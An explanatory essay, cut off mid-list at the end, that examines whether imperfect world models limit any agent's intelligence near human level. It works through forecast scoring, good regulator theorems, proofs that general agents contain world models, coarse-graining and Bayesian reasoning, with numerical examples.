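# Whether an Agent's Models of the World Can Be Accurate Enough to Outperform Humans, and the Limits of Probabilistic Modelling

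## The argument from imperfect models, and the terms it needs

A model of the world is anything that can be used to work out what will happen, or how likely it is, given a situation and an action. Examples include an engineer's equations and whatever goes on in a person's head before they cross a street. Models matter to the theory of intelligence because an agent pursuing goals has to choose among actions, and the choice seems to depend on what each action would lead to. No model of the real world is exact, and some writers infer from this that there is a limit to how intelligent any agent can be. Some of them add that the limit is close to the level humans have already reached, which would mean that machines could never outperform people by much. This argument comes up mostly in debates over superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people across nearly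 all tasks, but its premises concern any agent, including humans.

### Models, predictions and uncertainty

A driver is behind a lorry on a two-lane road, with a car coming the other way. The lorry is doing 80 km/h. The driver would overtake at 100 km/h and has to gain about 55 metres on the lorry to get past it, which takes ten seconds. In that time the driver covers 278 metres and the oncoming car, at 90 km/h, covers 250, so the two cars need to start roughly 530 metres apart. This calculation is a model. "A gap of 550 metres is enough" is a prediction, a statement about the outcome that follows from the model once the situation and the action are filled in. Drivers don't do this sum, but their judgement serves the same purpose. The model can be wrong. If the oncoming car is really doing 110 km/h, the manoeuvre needs 584 metres, so the prediction is false and overtaking with a 550-metre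 gap ends in a crash.

A probabilistic model gives probabilities for outcomes instead of a single outcome. The driver would have "550 metres is enough nine times in ten" instead of "550 metres is enough", and the one in ten chance that it is too short is a good reason to stay behind the lorry.

Two more seconds of watching the other car, or a radar, would remove some of the driver's doubt. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty is the part that more data or better thinking would remove. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty remains for any predictor, even with every observation that is physically available. The standard example is the moment at which a radioactive atom decays, which *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) lists among the physical limits on any thinking machine. Everyday cases are harder to classify. A driver can't see a deer behind a hedge, but a thermal camera might,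 so uncertainty that no unaided human could remove may still be reducible for a machine with other sensors.

The driver can tell fairly well where the oncoming car will be in five seconds, but knows only what average traffic on that road suggests about where it will be in an hour. The prediction horizon is the time ahead beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. The World Meteorological Organization's site on checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, often the long-run average. With that reference, the horizon is the point where skill falls to zero. The horizon can be short in chaotic systems, where small measurement errors grow exponentially.

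Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible agent's in the same environment. If the best possible driver would average 40 minutes on this commute and ours averages 43, just as safely, ours has a regret of three minutes a trip. Even the best possible driver cannot see through hills, so an agent can have zero regret without perfect foresight.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% earns one of two scores:

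Event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
Event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives a baseline score of 0.25, which a forecaster who always says 50% gets whatever happens.

Published Brier scores use two different scales. The version above runs from 0 to 1. The original, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), adds up the squared errors for both answers, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open still uses the original, and according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a 70% forecast that comes true scores 0.18. For yes-or-no questions, halving such scores converts them to the 0-to-1 scale. In March 2026 ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, switched its leaderboard to a "Brier index", which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured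 Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), with an adjustment for how hard each question is. Higher is better on this index, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50 before the adjustment.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days:

Rain on 7 of the 10 days: 7/10 = 0.70, well calibrated
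Rain on 4 of the 10 days: 4/10 = 0.40, badly overconfident

Brier tabulated 85 real rain forecasts in this way. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In Brier's smaller set of ten forecasts, it rained on three occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 (on the 0 to 1 version). The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.095, because the forecaster could to some extent tell the wet occasions from the dry ones. Resolution is this ability to separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

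The Brier score also puts numbers on the two kinds of uncertainty. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, works out what a perfect forecaster would score, meaning one who always states the true probability q. The average is q(1 − q), which comes to 0.25 for an event with a true chance of 50% and 0.09 for one with a true chance of 10%. A forecaster whose stated probability is off by an amount e adds e² to that:

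expected score = q(1 − q) + e²

A better model could remove the e² term, but no model can reduce q(1 − q). Saying 20% when the true probability is 10% raises the expected score from 0.09 to 0.10. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.167, and forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 in either direction had a median of 0.179.

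So there is a floor that no forecaster's score can get below on average, and it may be well above zero. In a simulation we know q and can work out how far above the floor a forecaster is. This is harder with real events because we see only whether the event happened, as Hoessly points out for individual patients. A score of 0.179 could belong to a nearly perfect forecaster with hard questions or to a mediocre one with easy questions. The floor also depends on what the forecaster can observe, since a new instrument can justify a forecast of 95% for an event that previously warranted only 50%.

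### The four premises

The argument from imperfect models, in full, has four premises:

1. Intelligent action depends on accurate models.
2. All models of the real world are imperfect.
3. Imperfect models cap what any agent can achieve.
4. The cap lies near human level.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence makes much of the case for the early premises. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) counts an action as more intelligent than another if it reaches the same goal, on the same information, using less of some resource such as energy. The direct route to a ball you have kicked over a fence is the intelligent one, but it may not be if the garden belongs to an angry neighbour. Choosing a route then requires a model that predicts what the neighbour will do, and this need for a predictive model is premise 1.

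For premise 2, Lawrence draws on Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse it all. Nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect. Lawrence identifies three obstacles to achieving this: we work with simplified models instead of the true laws, we lack almost all the data, and even with both the laws and the data, the computation may be intractable. Laplace knew this, and introduced the intellect, now called Laplace's demon, to explain why we need probability.

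Premise 3 is plausible if one accepts the other two. An agent whose model is wrong somewhere will sometimes pick the worse action, like the driver who trusts the figure of 550 metres.

If all three premises are true, there is some level of performance, C, that no agent exceeds. Human performance, H, is then at most C, but the premises don't determine the size of the gap. The speed of light limits both runners and cars, yet cars are faster than runners. The premises also apply to human brains as much as to computers. They imply that every model has errors, but some models could still have far fewer than others. The conclusion that nothing can far surpass humans requires premise 4, which needs its own support. In terms of the Brier score, one would have to show that the remaining human error is nearly all q(1 − q) and hardly any e², or that removing the e² would take more resources than anyone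 could ever have.

Writers who accept the ceiling differ on where it is. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to the limit, and little reason why the limit must be far beyond it. Kaj Sotala, replying to Lawrence in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), points out that limits to prediction do not imply that humans are near them. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems, because digital systems gain speed, memory and perfect copies of themselves as computing power grows. They list several limits, including the finite precision of measurement and the fact that experiments on things like economies run in real time,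 but think such limits seldom settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

### Lawrence's reply to Bostrom

Lawrence had already stated premises 2 and 3 clearly in 2016, in a reply to *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that choosing well requires valuing each option, which requires predicting the future. Possible futures multiply exponentially as one looks further ahead, so nobody can work through them all. People and computers therefore compress the world into abstractions that are simple enough to handle but still good enough to predict with. Each abstraction differs from the real world in unknown ways, and the resulting uncertainty accumulates as the prediction runs forward, until it dominates the forecast. "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates," Lawrence wrote,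 in a passage that Sotala quotes at length in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*. Because intelligent decisions depend on prediction, they are limited by how well the future can be predicted.

The step about computation is weaker than it looks. Lawrence next says that reducing model uncertainty takes exponentially more computation, which makes improvement difficult but not impossible. If each extra day of useful forecast takes ten times as much computing, a machine with a thousand times the computing power gains three days. The value of those days depends on the task, and they would be very useful to someone deciding when to evacuate a coast.

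Lawrence compares intelligence with precision in machining. Once machines began to make the parts of other machines, precision went far beyond what a craftsman could do by hand, though no lathe will ever be infinitely precise. The comparison is reasonable for premise 3 but doesn't support premise 4, because the limit on precision in machining turned out to be far above human level.

Lawrence did not assert premise 4. In the 2016 reply, Lawrence treated the position of the ceiling relative to human intelligence as an open question, but tended to agree with Bostrom that it is far ahead. Lawrence doubted that the results would be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggested. Computers were already far ahead of people at predicting the weather, for instance, and Lawrence did not find that unimaginable.

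Some of Lawrence's later remarks are harsher. The blog post *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) calls the promise of superintelligence "just as silly" as that of perpetual motion, although a footnote narrows the target to a "superintelligence singularity", meaning runaway self-improvement. Two months later, in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), Lawrence wrote that he did not know whether one could prove an impossibility theorem for intelligences like Laplace's demon. By October, his slides in *Information and Intelligence* (2026) had a question mark after the comparison with perpetual motion. The physical limit in those slides is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At that minimum, one joule is enough for some 300 billion billion erasures, so the principle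 on its own gives no reason to put the ceiling near human level, just as the impossibility of perpetual motion does not prevent engines from being stronger than horses.

### What "outperform humans" can mean

Premise 4 is also vague until one says which humans and which tasks. Genewein and colleagues call a system "human-level" if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. By their definition, a superintelligent system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time, and on virtually every kind of task people care about. This excludes systems such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go.

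Lawrence reads Bostrom's definition as requiring a machine to outperform humans in every intellectual capability. In a 2016 reply, Lawrence objects that this may be impossible, because abilities can trade off against each other. People can take in or give out only about 60 bits of language per second, by an estimate Lawrence cites, whereas computers exchange billions. If human emotional intelligence grew out of the effort to understand one another through such a narrow channel, a machine without that limit might never fully match it. This is the closest Lawrence comes to saying that humans cannot be surpassed, and it counts only against surpassing them in everything at once. A machine could have less emotional intelligence than humans and still be far better at medicine, engineering and finance.

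Tools complicate the comparison further. An unaided person cannot forecast the weather as well as a computer, but meteorologists normally use computers. Genewein and colleagues call human performance a moving target for this reason, and note that if every tool counts, people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and using it. If people use no tools, weather forecasting already refutes premise 4 for at least one task. The version still in dispute compares machines with the best experts, or with teams of them using ordinary tools, over most of the tasks that matter to people.

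## Whether capable action requires a model of the world

Premise 1 is that intelligent action depends on accurate models. This seems obviously true of a driver deciding whether to overtake, but less obviously true of a thermostat, which keeps a room warm without predicting anything. If an agent could be highly capable without a model, errors in models would not limit it, and the argument for a ceiling would fail. Several researchers have tried to settle the question by proof.

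### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to show that controlling a system requires modelling it is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), a paper from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In their set-up, the system is in some state S, which varies at random. A regulator takes an action R, which can depend on S, and the state and action together fix an outcome Z. For a heating system, S might be the weather outside, R the heater setting and Z the room temperature.

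Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, Z, as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always takes the same action in the same state, so that R is a function of S. The proof is short. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always took the action leading to that one, the outcomes would vary less, so it can't have been the most successful regulator to begin with. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, works through a case with three equally likely states. The regulator gets outcome 1 in two of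 them, and in the third it tosses a coin between outcome 1 and outcome 3:

With the coin: outcome 1 has probability 5/6 and outcome 3 has 1/6, entropy 0.65 bits
Without the coin: outcome 1 has probability 1, entropy 0 bits

If both actions led to the same outcome, the coin would do no harm, but Conant and Ashby regard it as needless complexity, which is why the theorem covers only the simplest regulators.

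Conant and Ashby concluded from their good regulator theorem that anyone designing a regulator must now make a model, and that a brain must work by building models of its environment. The proof supports much less than this. In it, a "model" is any fixed rule that leads from states to actions, including a rule to do the same thing every time. By this definition, a lid that always keeps rain out of a water tank is a model of the weather, and it is a good regulator because the outcome never varies. Harwood objects to calling such constant rules models, and thinks the theorem on its own shows little about models. The theorem's standard for good regulation is also different from success in the everyday sense, because it requires only that outcomes have low entropy, and a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F (177 °C) meets that standard.

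A side remark by Conant and Ashby is more helpful to premise 1. A room thermostat turns on the heating only after the room gets too cold. It needs no forecast, but some variation in temperature always remains. A regulator that senses the cause of a disturbance can act before the disturbance has any effect. In their example, a cow's brain triggers extra heat production when its blood cools, but if ice-cold air is driven past the cow, its blood gets warmer without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have already sensed the cold. Reacting this early only works if something in the cow links cold skin now to cold blood later, and that link is a simple model in the ordinary sense.

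### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the 1970 proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that merely copied the state as its action would count as a model. Wentworth repairs the theorem by requiring the regulator to remember information.

Imagine a courier who studies a map of a city, hands it back, and only then learns the delivery address. If the address is always the same, the courier needs to remember one route. If it could be anywhere, forgetting any street might spoil some delivery, so the courier has to remember the whole map. Wentworth's regulator is in the same position. It receives a first batch of information and keeps a summary, and then a second batch determines which task it faces. Wentworth proves that the summary must be equivalent to a full list of probabilities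 for the system's possible states, given the first batch, under four conditions:

- The regulator acts optimally.
- The information arrives in at least two batches.
- The summary is as small as it can be without any loss of performance.
- The tasks are varied enough that, whenever two lists of probabilities differ, the best action differs for at least one task.

Such a summary is a probabilistic model by any standard. But the proof's conditions are strict. No real agent acts optimally in everything, and nobody thinks brains keep the smallest possible summary. An agent that is merely very good could leave things out of its summary, and the proof doesn't cover it.

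*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) instead drops nearly all the conditions. It defines a good regulator as one that, given a suitable start, can keep itself and its environment within some set of desired states indefinitely. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C, with the heater on only when the room is below 23 °C. An observer can then treat "heater on" as a belief that the room is between 19 and 23 °C. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can do this for every good regulator, and that the beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and senses. These beliefs are only lists of what is possible, without probabilities.

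The model may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective who rules out suspects one by one would match what the detective really knows. In this version of the theorem, the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. The theorem therefore offers premise 1 little support. If a doorstop can do its job perfectly with a trivial model, the theorem gives no reason to think that better performance needs a more accurate one.

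Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the 1970 result to regulators that observe only part of the system. He stresses that theorems of this kind concern how a regulator responds to its inputs and do not specify its internal structure. A reader of the post objected that an ordinary thermostat regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything.

### The case against models

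In his 1991 article "Intelligence without representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks turned this kind of objection into a general position. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) summarises it as the claim that the world is its own best model. On this view, agents can produce all intelligent behaviour by sensing and acting in a continuous loop, without an explicit representation of the world.

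There is a strong case that an agent can act capably without a model of the world. A stored model goes out of date, and its errors build up the further ahead it is used to predict, whereas a new observation is current. A driver following a lorry can watch the gap and brake when it shrinks, without predicting the lorry's speed. Very simple machines can also work this way. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a cart with two light sensors, each of which drives the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor gets more light, the right wheel turns faster and the cart swings towards the lamp. If someone moves the lamp, the cart follows, though no part of it stores the lamp's position. Virgo and colleagues cite Braitenberg's work among examples from Artificial Life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in artificial systems, where agents manage with no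 apparent model.

Modern AI has a version of this idea in "model-free" agents, which developers train to choose actions directly, without a separate component that predicts what the actions will lead to. Richens and colleagues accept that the success of such agents across many tasks has largely supported Brooks's view, but they add that there is growing evidence that models form inside these systems anyway. For example, researchers have found the position on a game board encoded in a neural network's internal activity.

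Feedback is most useful when mistakes show up early and are easy to correct. A driver following a lorry can keep adjusting, but one who pulls out to overtake may not see that the gap is too short until it is too late to pull back in. Someone who plants an orchard waits years to find out whether the soil was right. In such cases the agent has to commit before it can observe the result, and Brooks's slogan does not help it choose.

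### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about agents that have to commit themselves in this way. The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, and makes no assumption about its internal workings or training.

The agent's environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The agent always sees which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. A model of this world is a list of estimates of all the probabilities.

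The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair works with the chance of finding an engineer.

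If an agent has failure rate d, its chance of success on every goal up to depth n must be at least (1 − d) times that of the best possible agent. For example, if d is 0.1 and the best possible robot gets the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, ours must do so at least 72% of the time.

The proof is a method for working out P from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know the chance that a robot's gripper picks up a cup. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives, both of which involve ten attempts:

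- Press the red button, then succeed at most k times.
- Press the green button, then succeed more than k times.

The robot can't satisfy both, and the first button it presses shows which one it is aiming for. We ask again with different values of k. If the true chance is 0.7, the best robot chooses as follows:

k = 6: at most 6 successes has a 35% chance and more than 6 has 65%, so it presses green
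k = 7: at most 7 successes has a 62% chance and more than 7 has 38%, so it presses red

The switch at k = 7 gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and result produces a model of the whole environment, and more attempts give finer estimates. A robot with a failure rate above zero will sometimes pick the worse alternative, but only when the two have similar chances. With d = 0.1, the worse alternative must still have a chance of at least 47%, so the switch can't move far from the right place.

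Richens and colleagues show that the error in a probability recovered in this way is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

Each attempt uses up two sub-goals, and the button press uses one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1:

n = 51: √(0.5/45) ≈ 0.105
n = 5,001: √(0.5/4,500) ≈ 0.0105

An agent that is competent at goals about a hundred times deeper must therefore have probabilities about ten times more accurate. This holds even for rather poor agents. With d = 0.9, an agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but at depth 5,001 the error in its probabilities is still at most 0.032.

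The formula allows larger errors for rare events, relative to their probability. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at depth 51 and d = 0.1 is 0.0067, more than six times the probability. So an agent can be good at fairly long tasks while knowing almost nothing about rare events.

### What kind of model, and for which agents

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, contains the information in an accurate model. They don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that any part of the agent looks like a map, so the theorem doesn't show that Brooks was wrong about how to build an agent. A huge table of what to do in each situation would satisfy the theorem, because the table would determine the model's probabilities. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the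 term "world model" is still loosely defined, and that learning a policy needn't involve explicit modelling, though effective decisions often require the policy to capture how the environment behaves. If a model is anything from which one can work out what is likely to happen, then a capable model-free agent has one.

A second theorem in the paper identifies agents that need no model even in this broad sense. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all have to be met immediately after its first action, its choices reveal nothing about any of the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. Suppose every button in a room opens the door with the same probability. Whichever button the agent presses, the choice is optimal, whether that probability is 1% or 99%. An agent with immediate goals only has to know which action is best, not how likely it is to succeed.

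The room thermostat falls outside the first theorem for another reason. It works over long periods but has only one goal. Wentworth's courier could also manage with very little knowledge of the city if he had one fixed address. In both proofs, the agent must have a model because its tasks vary. But the number of goals doesn't have to be enormous. Recovering one probability takes about as many goals as there are attempts in the longest goal.

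The theorem also leaves out agents that learn as they go. In the button example, the robot's first action commits it to one of the alternatives, so it has to know the odds before acting. In most real tasks, an agent can gather information along the way, as when a visitor to an unfamiliar city asks for directions or a cook tastes the soup. An agent that started out ignorant but learned quickly would fail the theorem's test. It could still be very capable, but it would have learned a model in the process.

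Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, ten agents for each amount, and then tried to recover the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average errors fell as the agents got more experience and as the goals got deeper:

| Greatest goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 10,000 steps of experience |
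|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The method still recovered fairly accurate models from them. The experiment has limited bearing on Brooks's position, however, because the researchers built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The results show that the method can find an existing model, but they are not evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

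### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original proof covers only agents that never act at random and always see the state they are in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or choice would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Below that rate, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large, so the switch is again visible in how often it picks each one. The guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't randomise. With P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the greatest possible error is 0.189 instead of 0.105 at depth 51, and 0.0134 instead of 0.0105 at depth 5,001.

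Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most 7 successes in 10 attempts" is a list of 968 different sequences of successes and failures when written out in full. For agents that don't randomise, one can replace it with a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If an optimal agent would rather try for two successes in a row than for one failure, then P² is at least 1 − P, so P is at least about 0.62. Richens and colleagues had already used goals like these in their experiment, with weaker guarantees.

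The result about hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never has any idea where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so after the first action the agent can wander at random and do as well as any other agent. It may achieve its goal without finding out that it has. It needs knowledge only for the first choice, when it must know which alternative is likelier.

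This differs from the real world, where agents mostly have to deal with what they can observe. If the goals refer only to observations, and all states look alike, an optimal agent needs to know nothing about the environment. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than quick success. The extension makes it harder to dismiss the theorem as peculiar to fully observable worlds, but nobody has yet worked out how much an agent must know about the hidden parts of a world when its goals concern only what it can observe.

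### What this implies about a ceiling

Richens and colleagues start from a version of premise 2, that the complexity of real-world systems and the shortage of data limit how accurately anyone can model them. They conclude that if general competence requires an accurate model, the ability of any agent, natural or artificial, to generalise is "ultimately bounded by their ability to learn how the world works". They expect that agents with guaranteed competence at long tasks will be confined to domains whose workings we can feasibly learn. In other domains, agents will have to learn on the job, and they will learn no faster than the world responds to their actions.

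This is the best support for premise 1, and it also lends some support to premise 3. The inference is sound for the kind of competence the theorem is about. Suppose an agent's choices imply a probability of 0.7 for an event whose true probability is 0.5. The error of 0.2 is greater than the theorem's bound of 0.105, so the agent can't have a failure rate of 10% or less on all goals of depth 51. More computing power won't help if the data needed to correct the estimate don't exist.

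But this is a very demanding standard of competence, because the failure rate covers the agent's worst result over every goal of the given depth, including goals nobody would set, such as picking up a cup at most 1,250 times in 2,500 attempts. An agent could be very bad at some of these goals and still excel at medicine or engineering. A limit on guaranteed competence at every goal therefore doesn't rule out very high performance on most tasks people care about.

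The theorem also doesn't show where the limit lies relative to human performance. The failure rate, like regret, is relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 2% of the time, an agent that achieves it 1.8% of the time has a failure rate of just 10%. When the world is hard to control, every agent succeeds less often, including the best possible one, so the difficulty alone doesn't show how close humans are to the best.

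A model can also be accurate in the theorem's sense without predicting what will actually happen. An agent that knows that P is exactly 0.5 has a perfect model of the gripper but still can't tell whether the next attempt will succeed. The theorem limits e², the part of the Brier score due to error in the stated probability, but doesn't change the floor. For an even chance and d = 0.1, e² is at most 0.011 at depth 51 and 0.0001 at depth 5,001, compared with a floor of 0.25. Uncertainty comes to dominate long forecasts, as Lawrence points out, but this doesn't prevent an agent from meeting the theorem's standard, provided that it can learn how uncertain things are.

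The same formula applies to humans. Suppose that an expert's estimates of even chances were off by 0.1 and a machine's by 0.01. The expert could not keep the failure rate down to 10% on all goals deeper than 56, while the formula would not rule this out for the machine until depth 5,556. Measurements of human and machine accuracy are needed to know whether the real difference is anything like this.

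## What probability offers when an exact model is out of reach

An agent can know the right probabilities without knowing what will happen next, so premise 2 doesn't determine how good a probabilistic model can be. The reasons for using probability here go back to the 1814 essay in which Laplace described the all-knowing intellect.

Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 translation), held that a molecule of air follows a path just as definite as a planet's orbit. Astronomers knew enough to correctly predict that Halley's comet would return in 1759, but nobody knows enough to predict the molecule's path. We usually know only some of what matters, and Laplace described probability as "relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge".

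His example has three urns, A, B and C. One contains only black balls and the other two only white. Someone is about to draw a ball from urn C, and three onlookers give the probability that it will be black:

Knows nothing more: 1/3
Knows that A is white: 1/2
Knows that A and B are white: 1

All three are right, given what they know, even though the colour of the balls in urn C never changes. Laplace thought all uncertainty was reducible like this, but an agent can use probabilities in the same way for irreducible uncertainty.

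### Leaving out detail

A cubic metre of air in an ordinary room contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. Their paths are chaotic, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the pressure of the air follows from just three numbers: how many molecules there are (N), the temperature in kelvins (T) and the volume in cubic metres (V). With k for Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number from physics:

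p = NkT/V = 2.5 × 10²⁵ × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 293 / 1 ≈ 101,000 pascals

This is normal atmospheric pressure. Describing a system by a few large-scale quantities and leaving out the detail beneath them is known as coarse-graining.

Probability explains why the missing detail matters so little. Each molecule is equally likely to be in the left or right half of the box. With 100 molecules, the share on the left typically differs from 50% by about 5 percentage points. With N molecules, the typical difference is 1/(2√N), which is about one ten-trillionth for a cubic metre of air. Knowing the position of every molecule would therefore not noticeably improve a prediction of the pressure.

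Coarse-graining can also work when there is no shortcut to an exact prediction. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. At least one of the 256 possible rules, rule 110, is computationally irreducible, meaning there is no faster way to find the row's state after a million steps than to work through all million.

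Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a rule that predicts the blocks without reference to the cells inside them. They found one for 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a simple rule, in which a block stays 1 only if both neighbouring blocks are also 1. A run of nine such blocks shrinks from both ends and is gone after five steps of this rule.

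Some of the 240 successes are of little use. One coarse-graining of rule 110 predicts only that the pattern 01010 will never appear after the start, and another only reduces 64 possible block values to 63. A predictable coarse description may leave out whatever we wanted to know. Gas pressure is a favourable case because engineers want to know the pressure and don't care about single molecules.

A coarse-grained model also requires the large-scale quantities to behave regularly. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that there are limits on what any intelligence could predict, but accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its details are not. In some systems, even the statistics change unpredictably. If a neuron behaved like that, they say, no simple model of it would be good enough, and a brain simulation would have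 to work at a finer scale, perhaps that of proteins.

### Revising beliefs and choosing actions

Probabilities can also express degrees of belief, which an agent revises as evidence comes in. Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the probability each hypothesis had beforehand by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Laplace applies it to an urn with two balls, each of which may be white or black. You draw a ball, put it back and draw again, and get white both times. Either one ball is white or both are, and Laplace treats the two hypotheses as equally likely beforehand:

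One white: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, rescaled to 1/5
Both white: 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, rescaled to 4/5

The probability that the next draw will also be white is then 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10.

The answer depends on the starting probabilities. If someone had filled the urn by tossing a coin for each ball, a mixed urn would have been twice as likely as an all-white one, and the answer would be 5/6. The difference shrinks with more evidence. After ten white draws in a row, the two starting points give 99.95% and 99.90%.

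Bayes' rule doesn't supply the starting probabilities. Solomonoff induction is one proposal for choosing them, and it favours hypotheses that a short computer program can express. Bayes' rule also doesn't help if the true hypothesis isn't among those being considered, a problem known as misspecification.

Better hypotheses can matter more than extra data. Laplace calculates odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow, using only the record of 1,826,213 sunrises in 5,000 years. He adds that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes day and night.

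To choose an action, an agent can multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. This gives the action's expected value, which Laplace calls "mathematical hope". Suppose a builder can cover an unfinished roof for €40, and rain on an uncovered roof does €100 of damage:

50% chance of rain: expected damage €50, so cover the roof
20% chance of rain: expected damage €20, so leave it uncovered

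Some covers will be unnecessary and some uncovered roofs will get wet, but over many days this policy costs less than any other based on the same forecasts. The values needn't be money. Laplace, following Daniel Bernoulli, reckons that a gambler who owns 100 francs and stakes 50 on a fair coin toss is as well off as someone with 87 francs for certain, because losing 50 francs hurts more than winning 50 helps.

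### Why beliefs should obey the rules of probability

These methods assume that degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. Each degree of belief must lie between 0 and 1, a certain truth must get 1, and if two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. The two best-known arguments for obeying these rules are the Dutch book argument and Cox's theorem.

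The Dutch book argument comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, with one usually unstated assumption made explicit, the premises are:

- If you believe a claim to degree q, you regard q dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, whether you are buying or selling.
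- If you regard several bets as fair one by one, you regard them as fair together.
- If your degrees of belief break the rules of probability, someone can make a Dutch book against you from bets you regard as fair.
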